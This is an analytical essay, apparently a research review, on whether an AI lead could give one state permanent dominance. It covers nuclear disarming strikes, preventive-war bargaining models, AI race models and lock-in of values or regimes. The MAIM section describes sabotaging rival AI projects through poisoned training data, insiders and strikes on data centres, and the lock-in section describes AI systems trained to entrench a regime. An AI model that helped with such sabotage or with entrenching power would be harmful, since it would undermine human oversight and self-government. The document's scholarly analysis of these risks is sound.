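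China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, so AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can hide the trucks under netting or in tunnels, build decoys and drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

A missile defence system must track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If a system did work, the country whose missiles it stopped could instead use underwater drones or smuggle small bombs into the other side's cities.

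An attack on the command network might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more weapons. But some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. Hackers could not test their software on the real network without revealing themselves.

To see how well an attacker would have to do, suppose the defender has 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance of being destroyed before launch or intercepted afterwards.

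| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

In reality the chances are not independent. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed it could face all of them. A failure in the defender's command network could also disable many weapons at once. That would improve the attacker's chance of complete success but make the outcome harder to predict.

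People disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics believe that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that it makes little difference who has more weapons left. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage by destroying as many enemy weapons as possible, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who takes this view might attack, or threaten to, with a much smaller technological lead than complete success would require.

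### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

Doubts about small arsenals are much older than AI. In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1968) argued that nuclear weapons do not make small countries the equals of large ones. He used a rule for how many weapons an attacker needs to destroy a protected target:

weapons needed ∝ (average miss distance)² / (explosive yield)^(2/3)

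Missiles that land ten times closer to their targets reduce the number needed by a factor of 100. Getting the same reduction from bigger explosions would take 1,000 times the yield. Wohlstetter calculated that 20 or so Soviet missiles, roughly 2 percent of the Soviet force, could destroy France's planned bombers and land-based missiles with 90 percent confidence if each carried ten accurate warheads. French submarines at sea would have been much harder to destroy, though he thought a large navy and a thin missile defence could deal with a few of them.

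The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual destruction was ending. In 2017 they calculated that the chance of one American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. If warhead failures were independent, firing two at each silo would leave about four of every 100 silos intact. They also thought better sensors were making mobile weapons easier to find.

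*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that great powers' ability to retaliate has been secure because disarming them costs too much, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of the millions that older weapons would have killed. The lower death toll would weaken one of the reasons for Truman's restraint.

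Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two rocket companies he examines, research accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for about 21 percent. If AI did all this work for free, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. To reach a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects cheaper components to help, and he thinks military products have more paperwork to eliminate. He illustrates the effect with an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, against a missile that costs $1 million. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the defender could add cheap decoys.

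### How quickly the laggard could respond

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would make it safe to invade a nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). He points out that a disarming strike would happen only once, would depend on thousands of things going right and could not be realistically rehearsed. Simulations would rest on guesses about secret systems, and the attacker would have no good way to check them. Some information may be unavailable to any intelligence, such as the result of a coin a general tosses in private to decide where to send his forces.

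AI would also help countries hide their weapons. The Modern War Institute article describes false images inserted into an enemy's satellite data and underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. According to the article, any decisive lead in finding weapons would probably be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

How long a technological lead lasts depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast its rivals adapt. A country can hang netting over roads within weeks, but a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. Winter-Levy adds that rivals would see a leader filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have some time to respond. They might not notice that it had learned to find their launchers in data it already collected. A lead of a few months in AI is therefore most dangerous if it improves existing sensors, because the leader can use it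 without building anything first.

Even if the leading power found all of a rival's nuclear weapons, it would still have to believe that it had. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons, and act on it without a test. Caution seems likely, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine over their own judgement, even when its output is wrong but presented with high confidence. The leading power might then attack without the capability it thought it had.

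If the arsenal does survive, it can protect a country that is far behind in almost everything else. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but cannot make it give up what it cares about most. North Korea also has artillery within range of Seoul and borders China, a powerful neighbour, so its nuclear weapons do not fully explain this.

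Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, however. The rest would depend on the leading power's restraint, or on an ally willing to risk its own cities to defend them. A leading power that could not disarm Russia or China might still dominate most other states.

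## What rivals do when they see a gap opening

A government that expects a rival to pull far ahead can act before that happens. It can attack, sabotage the rival's work, speed up its own, look for allies, bargain for a share of the gains or submit. The argument's fifth premise fails if resistance or a bargain stops the leader in time.

Rivals seem to have good reason to bargain, because war harms both sides. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of two countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, both would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that rational leaders fight anyway mainly because they hide information from each other and cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

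His example of hidden information is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. A country with a secret lead in AI would have a similar problem, since a demonstration might persuade its rivals to give way but would also help them prepare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win.

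### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Even if both sides agree about who is stronger, a rising state has trouble making a believable promise to be generous later. Once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to the old ones. Fearon points out that its rival, knowing this in advance, may fear the peace it will have to accept even if it doesn't fear an invasion. If Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over a country that depended on oil.

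A model with two periods shows when this leads to war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war today with probability p. The war would decide who gets the prize in both periods, and would cost the declining state a share c of it each time. The declining state values the second period at δ times the first. If it attacks now, it can expect:

war today = (1 + δ)(p − c)

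If it waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ. The most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize. Tomorrow, the rising state will offer only as much as its rival could then get by fighting:

best peace = 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)

War is the better choice when δΔ > 1 − p + c. With p = 0.7, c = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.35, so the declining state attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 37 percentage points.

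| Chance of winning, today and tomorrow | Best peace | War today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 1.43 | 1.27 | Peace |
| 70% and 30% | 1.24 | 1.27 | War |
| 70% and 10% | 1.05 | 1.27 | War |

The model assumes that there are only two states, that both know all these numbers and that neither minds risk. It also assumes that they can divide the prize in any proportion, that a war settles the dispute permanently and that only war can stop the shift in power.

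Smaller shifts in power can cause war when the bargaining never ends. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models this case, with the declining state making the offers. If both states are patient, the declining one fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in power and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 5 percent, a shift of just over 5 percentage points is enough. The two-period model needs a much larger shift because one period is half the game, so getting the whole prize today makes up for much of what the declining state will lose later. In an endless game, one period's prize is worth almost nothing by comparison.

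The amount war would destroy matters just as much. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This is why a laggard would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed leader. If the laggard has a secure second-strike capability of its own, it also has less to fear from waiting. The danger is greatest when a technology threatens to take that capability away.

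Powell stresses that the shift in power must be rapid as well as large. A state that rises slowly can make small concessions year after year, and each year's change in power stays smaller than what both sides save by avoiding war. If AI compressed decades of military progress into months, the leader would have no time for such gradual concessions. The faster growth that supports the first premise therefore makes the fifth harder to satisfy.

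History offers little direct evidence about shifts of this size. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so most of those wars must have followed from smaller shifts, or from leaders who exaggerated the shifts they saw coming. Governments might also exaggerate the effects of AI.

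### Why Drexler and Gubrud doubted that a balance would hold

Drexler took the danger of pre-emption seriously. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book he wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a scenario in which a Japanese government laboratory builds the first assembler and keeps its methods quiet. European and American teams soon succeed with secret programmes too. The three powers have been at peace for years, but their military planners have to consider what the others could do, whatever their intentions. In war games, the planners find more and more ways the most advanced power could safely strike all the others. Defences seem possible in principle, but not in time. The scenario ends before it is clear whether negotiations will outpace weapons development.

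Gubrud reached a similar conclusion by asking questions that Cold War strategists had asked about nuclear weapons, including whether a side gains much by building faster than its rival. With self-replicating factories it would, because even a short delay would leave the slower side badly outnumbered. The weaker side might therefore start building early and in secret, then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. The stronger side might attack for the same reason if it saw a competitor catching up.

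How much a side gains by striking first in a crisis also matters. *Nanotechnology and International Security* describes oceans and orbits full of small weapons, with the two sides' machines mixed together. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment. Warnings between the victim's machines could travel no faster than light, so many would be destroyed before a warning reached them. As the number of machines grew, opposing machines would be closer together and surprise would give a greater advantage.

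In Powell's model, a first-strike advantage works like any other shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Gubrud's weapons would be new, however, so states would have no record of living at peace with them.

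An unstable balance does not reliably protect the weaker side, because a leader that expects an attack has a reason to strike first. If the strike succeeds, the leader may gain a dominance it might not otherwise have sought.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that finds war too dangerous might still be able to sabotage the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, so those states would disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start one.

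Rivals could begin by spying, then use hackers or disloyal employees to spoil the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model was disappointing. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling and power systems, then fire missiles at the data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could do little to prevent this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it, and rivals could attack it during construction.

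In terms of the two-period model, sabotage is a way of fighting that harms the attacker less than war would, so a state might use it to prevent a shift in power too small to justify a war. But war in the model settles who gets the prize, whereas sabotage only delays the leader, who can repair the damage and train the AI model again. The saboteurs would have to keep finding new ways in, perhaps against AI systems that were getting better at defending the project.

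Rivals would also have to know when to act. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what is running inside it, and a better training method may leave no visible trace. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies could follow most companies' work through a single unknown flaw in their phones or office software. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, which would protect its other secrets.

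Agreeing on what should trigger an attack may be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to produce better AI. Companies may approach this gradually, with no obvious day on which they reach it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on whether red lines would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people are worried about. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". If a government thinks its project is routine, the threat of sabotage will not deter it, and a rival that sees the project as a bid for world power may attack.

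The victim might also respond with force. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a lead of several months could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. The paper raises the questions of how escalatory such an attack would be and whether AI scientists would be legal targets in wartime. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if companies learned to resist hackers and other saboteurs, rivals would be left with only the threat of missiles, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

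To limit these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyber weapons so that they don't have to use missiles. They also suggest that states reach an understanding not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit their missile defences. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

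They favour covert attacks because training often goes wrong by itself, which makes sabotage hard to detect. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck will try again. To deter it, the saboteurs would have to reveal what they had done, and so risk the escalation they wanted to avoid.

MAIM is most convincing as an account of why two nuclear powers with good intelligence services might slow each other down. It offers less to countries that cannot hack or bomb a foreign data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, and they hope states will use the time to agree on inspections.

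### Racing when everyone could lose

A rival that is behind can also try to catch up, and may take more risks to do so. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in its summary of the model that a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

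Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by g and chooses a level of care s. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below s − g. If it does, its chance of enjoying the prize is about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e measures how much it minds losing, from 0 for a team that does not care who wins to 1 for a team that considers defeat as bad as disaster. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than g/e, so the leader can be only this careful without being overtaken:

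care = g / e, up to a maximum of 1

| Lead in skill (g) | How much the laggard minds losing (e) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | none |

A race is most dangerous when it is close and the rivals are bitter enemies. This is a problem for deterrence by sabotage, because an attack that slows the leader without stopping it makes the race closer.

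Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams in their model took more risks the more they knew about one another's skill and their own. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't tell how much care it would have to give up to win. Secrecy might therefore make a race safer. But a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The models cover different situations. In the older one, each team chooses its level of care once. Two firms trying to hold back over a long period each need some way to see whether the other is doing the same.

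Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, fear of coming second makes both sides deploy early, however large the catastrophe might be. The catastrophe would hurt both equally, so it doesn't affect each side's choice between deploying now and waiting. That conclusion fits leaders who believe their rival will go ahead anyway, because their own caution would then do little to protect them.

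Real governments have accepted very different risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control, just as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than communist.

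An arms race can also end in war when both sides keep up. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether to start the war at the moment that suited them best.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American officials who justify moving fast by saying that China is racing could help to push China into doing so.

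### Finding allies or giving in

Allies can help a state that is falling behind by pooling money, chips and researchers, which narrows the expected gap. They also make the group stronger today, and so more tempted to attack if the gap keeps growing. In the two-period model, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning attacks if it expects to lose about 37 points, while a coalition with a 90 percent chance attacks if it expects to lose about 16. A coalition that can keep its strength is therefore safer for everyone than one that can use it only once.

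Many states could neither attack nor sabotage the leader. In the two-period model, a state with less than about a 56 percent chance of winning accepts whatever the leader offers today and gives in tomorrow, even if it expects to become helpless. Gubrud observed that a country at another's mercy may seek an accommodation, whereas threats between roughly equal powers tend to make them more hostile. Giving in early may get a country better terms, but the leader can still change them later.

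### Sharing the lead or slowing it down

A leader can make its promises easier to believe by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon compares this to the historical European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let others make gains too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. A leader in AI could share its models, let rivals buy enough chips to keep up, or limit its own chip supply. Sharing a model is a stronger commitment than selling chips, because the leader can stop sales at any time but can't take back a copied file.

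In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that rivals develop dangerous technologies jointly and build "active shields", automated defences with built-in limits on their use for attack. If engineers from both sides worked on the same project, neither government would have to guess what the other was doing there. But either could use the results to continue the work in secret. An active shield would also have to work before anyone had weapons that could defeat it, and in the Foresight Institute's scenario the defences come too late.

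Gubrud knew that people could easily dismiss an outright ban on nanotechnology in weapons as impractical and unverifiable, but he thought cooperating governments could do a great deal. If they let one another monitor their territory, they could check that nobody was producing huge quantities of weapons or preparing factories to do so. He wanted these controls in place before any confrontation began, because *Nanotechnology and International Security* predicts that a serious crisis would make governments withdraw from a weak agreement. In the long run he saw no alternative to a single international security system, built by consent, that left countries free to make their own local laws.

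Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses in AI development. The abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, are the ones armed forces want, and without inspection each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Some AI companies have nevertheless begun to discuss slowing down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

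Evaluators could help companies check that their competitors were keeping a promise to slow down. If only American companies slowed down, though, their lead over Chinese ones would shrink. A smaller lead might reassure China, which would have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power. But in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a closer race is riskier unless hostility also falls.

The two governments have also started to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called it an AI dialogue in its statement. The channel could help prevent an accidental war. If a data centre went down, for instance, one government could ask the other whether the cause was an attack or an equipment failure. But talks alone would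 not stop the leading country from demanding more once it was stronger.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments. For example, the leading country might put its weapons under AI systems that would enforce only the agreed terms. Its rivals would need to inspect those systems and be sure that the leading country could not replace them. It would also have to offer this before its rivals decided that waiting was too dangerous.

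## Whether the leader's dominance would last

A country that defeated or outgrew all the others would still have to remain dominant. By 1914 Europeans and their former colonies held more than four fifths of the world's land, but most of the colonies that European states still ruled then became independent within about 60 years. The argument's last premise is that a leader with sufficiently advanced technology could remain dominant permanently.

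### How long empires have lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied how long ancient empires survived. His sample contained 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least t years is:

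P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average lifetime. In a distribution of this kind, an empire's age has no effect on its risk of collapse. With an average lifetime of 220 years, an empire had about a 1 in 220 chance of falling in the next year, whether it was new or 500 years old.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted more than 210. With that average, the formula predicts that about six would survive a thousand years, and at least five did. However, the lifetimes depend on what counts as one empire. The database lists the Roman and Byzantine Empires as a single state but each Chinese dynasty separately.

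Ciliberti also measured each empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. On average, empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their largest size and stayed there until they fell. A world power at its peak might therefore have little warning of its collapse.

Scheffer and colleagues (2023) disagree with Arbesman about age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, they found that the risk of collapse rose over a state's first 200 years and then levelled off. They studied 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, in which one of the researchers said that droughts and other disasters were often only triggers, and that their effect depended on a society's internal condition. Resilience, a website about social and environmental change, reports that the researchers found the same pattern in two databases.

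Neither result suggests that an empire becomes safer with age. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a world state would need an annual risk of collapse about 5,000 times lower than Ciliberti's average implies. But the empires in these samples all had neighbours that could attack them or help their rebels, so their lifetimes are weak evidence about how long a world state would last.

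### Why inequality can outlast an empire

Some of the advantages that build an empire outlast it. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) asked how far early technology predicts which countries are rich today. They recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500 in the territory of more than 100 modern countries. The list for the two earlier dates covered basic technologies such as writing, farming, wheeled vehicles and iron tools, and the list for 1500 included steel, paper, printing, firearms and ocean-going ships. They then gave each country a score from 0 to 1.

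| Region | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last column measures how heavily people use modern technologies such as telephones, cars and electricity, compared with the United States. We can compare regions within that column, but we can't compare its scores with those in the older columns.

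A country's technology score in 1500 predicted its income today, even after Comin and colleagues allowed for its continent and geography. The score in 1000 BC predicted technology in 1500 but did not reliably predict income today. In 1000 BC, Western Europe was well behind the Middle East and China, but by 1500 it had passed both.

Comin and colleagues think technological leads last because people who already have many technologies can adopt new ones more cheaply. For example, clockmakers' skills later helped them build precise factory machinery, and the first railways combined the steam engine with rails that mines already used. The researchers found the same persistence within individual sectors, such as transport or agriculture, after removing the effects of anything that influenced all of a country's sectors equally. This makes it less likely that good institutions or a favourable climate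 explain the whole pattern.

The data are crude because they record whether anyone in a territory used a technology, not how many people did, and give each country the score of its most advanced culture. For the two earlier dates, the researchers generally assumed that areas with written histories had reached the highest level, which hides differences among the leaders. *Another, Simpler Look* challenges their conclusion with data on economic complexity, income and city size over up to ten thousand years. It finds that the ranking of regions stays fairly stable for limited periods, but early advantages do not last indefinitely. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead* adds that Comin and his co-authors do not claim to predict the future, because technology now spreads much faster.

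The researchers found that a country's present income is linked much more strongly to the technology its people's ancestors used than to the technology once used in the place where they now live. EconLog (2016) notes that the same is true of early farming and political organisation. In 1500 the peoples of North America and Australia used few of the technologies on the list. The United States and Australia are rich today, and most of their inhabitants descend from people who arrived later, many of them from Europe. The settlers brought skills, laws and trading connections, took most of the land, and passed all of this on to their descendants, who kept it after Britain lost political control.

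An empire's government can fall while the inequality it created survives. But Britain can no longer control the United States or Australia, and Western Europe could not control China in 1500. Comin's results show that a technological lead can affect wealth for centuries, but not that it can support permanent domination.

### Whether AI could remove the usual causes of decline

Past leaders lost their dominance when others acquired their technology, when a ruler died, when subjects rebelled, when foreign rivals grew stronger, or when their own people stopped wanting an empire. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make institutions far more durable. They think it could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and that AI-based institutions could go on pursuing those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this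 lock-in, which they define as a sudden, large drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant government might keep its power. It would write a constitution and train an AI system whose goal was to enforce it. It would then put the system in charge of the country, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It would also store copies of the system in many places. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could start up an original copy and ask it whether they still followed the constitution as originally intended.

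Storing copies would give good protection against accidents. Suppose the government keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a given year, and repairs any damaged copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is then one in 10^20. But if the government made a mistake when it trained the system, all ten copies would contain the mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

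When rulers die, their successors often reverse their policies. MacAskill gives the example of Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. Rulers who did not age, or who could copy their minds into computers, might avoid this. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Soviet leadership, army and police with the copies. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. However, each copy might have wanted to be in charge, and a government of Stalin's copies could have been unusually prone to purges. Copies of an AI system whose only goal was to enforce a constitution would have less reason to fight one another.

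Automated police could suppress revolts, but MacAskill thinks rulers might not need them. After AGI arrives, most beings would probably be AI systems, and their designers could make them support the regime. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. He thinks a dictatorship whose subjects support it is much more likely than one whose subjects secretly hate it. Such support depends on designers being able to give AI systems exactly the preferences they want, and the regime would still have to control everyone born before it came to power.

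A government that controlled the whole world would have no rivals on Earth, and MacAskill expects institutions without competitors to last longer because nobody would force them to change. But if Scheffer and colleagues are right that a state's internal condition often decides whether it survives a shock, a government without rivals could still collapse. It might also become careless, because no rival could exploit its mistakes. MacAskill does not rule out rivals from beyond Earth. He thinks that if all life on Earth died out, there is roughly an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

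People also abandon the values that justified an empire, as many French people did during the Algerian war. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to prevent such changes in themselves. A religious believer might make his faith immune to evidence, for example, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Even if adults couldn't fix their own values, being able to choose their children's might remove one of the main ways that a society's values change.

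Rulers might have the power to fix their values but choose not to use it. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Jess Riedel, a physicist who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, under which a singleton based on AGI locks in its values only if those values are stable. A world government that kept holding elections and debating its principles might last for a very long time without fixing its values.

### Extending power a few years at a time

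A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably stay in power for ten years and, during that time, finds a way to stay for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period gives the regime enough time to secure a longer one.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk falls. If the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, it has about a 17 percent chance of surviving the first 17 periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. If the chance of failure also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 percent. If it instead has a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade, it will probably fall within 70 years. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the annual risk continuing to fall. No past government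 has kept its risk falling for long, and in Scheffer's sample the risk rose for two centuries.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called this lasting stability, or lock-in, one of the weakest points in his argument and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He also said that Overcoming Bias had criticised him for it.

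MacAskill expects the range of possible outcomes for the long-term future, measured by the variance in their value, to shrink by about a third this century. Most of that reduction would come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He does not claim that lock-in is certain, and his estimate depends on many guesses about technologies that do not exist.

### Claiming the Sun's energy

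Advanced technology might help least with the first cause of decline, the spread of technology. Once little is left to discover, the leader can no longer stay ahead by inventing, and others can catch up. To keep its position, it would have to stop them by force or own something they could not copy.

Davidson suggests in his Forethought essay that the leader could claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could collect all of it might raise its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. Suppose better technology gives the leader 90 percent of world output, but it has only 20 percent of the Earth's land and energy. Once other countries matched its technology, its share would fall towards 20 percent. But if it had already claimed 90 percent of the Sun's energy, its share would stay close to 90 percent, because resources on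 Earth would hardly matter by comparison.

This argument explains how a country could keep a dominant position it already had. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. It might get only 60 percent, especially if others realised that it could otherwise dominate them. It might get much more if starting first gave it a large advantage.

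A simple model shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose machines in space build more machines until they are using all the available sunlight, and neither side can take what the other has claimed. Both sides' machines double in number every D years. The leader starts with 1.5 times as many as the rest of the world, to match its 60 percent of output, and it starts L years earlier. When the sunlight runs out:

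leader's claim / everyone else's claim = 1.5 × 2^(L/D)

| Head start, in doubling times | Leader's share of the Sun's energy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 2.6 | 90% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 6 | 99% |

A head start of 2.6 doubling times is therefore enough for a leader with 60 percent of output to capture 90 percent of the energy. That is about 2.6 years if the machines double every year, and about 11 weeks if they double every month. The follower cannot catch up later, because whatever the leader takes first is no longer available.

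The leader might also do better than it does in the model. Collectors close to the Sun could block the light from a rival's collectors farther out, and a country with much stronger armed forces could stop other countries' launches. But the other countries would start with 40 percent of world output, and some would have nuclear weapons. They could see the launches and would know what they stood to lose. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty, though a rising power would find it hard to convince them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but has no means of enforcement.

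The leader could therefore go from 60 to 90 percent with no unusual technology except machines that reproduce in space, but only if the rest of the world started several doublings late and then accepted the result. A prior agreement on how to divide the solar system would prevent this, if the leader kept to it.

### How soon expansion to other stars could begin

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and the futurist Anders Sandberg calculated what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy humans could ever reach. They imagined machines taking apart Mercury to build solar collectors around the Sun, which they thought might take about three decades. The launches would then need only about six hours of the Sun's total energy output. MacAskill similarly estimates minutes or hours. The probes would carry AI systems and tiny robots that could build industry at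 their destinations, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

Six hours of the Sun's output is as much energy as the Earth receives in about 1.5 million years. A country could send a few small probes to nearby stars with far less energy, but it would need to control much of the Sun's output before it could try to claim whole galaxies. The contest for the solar system would therefore probably come first.

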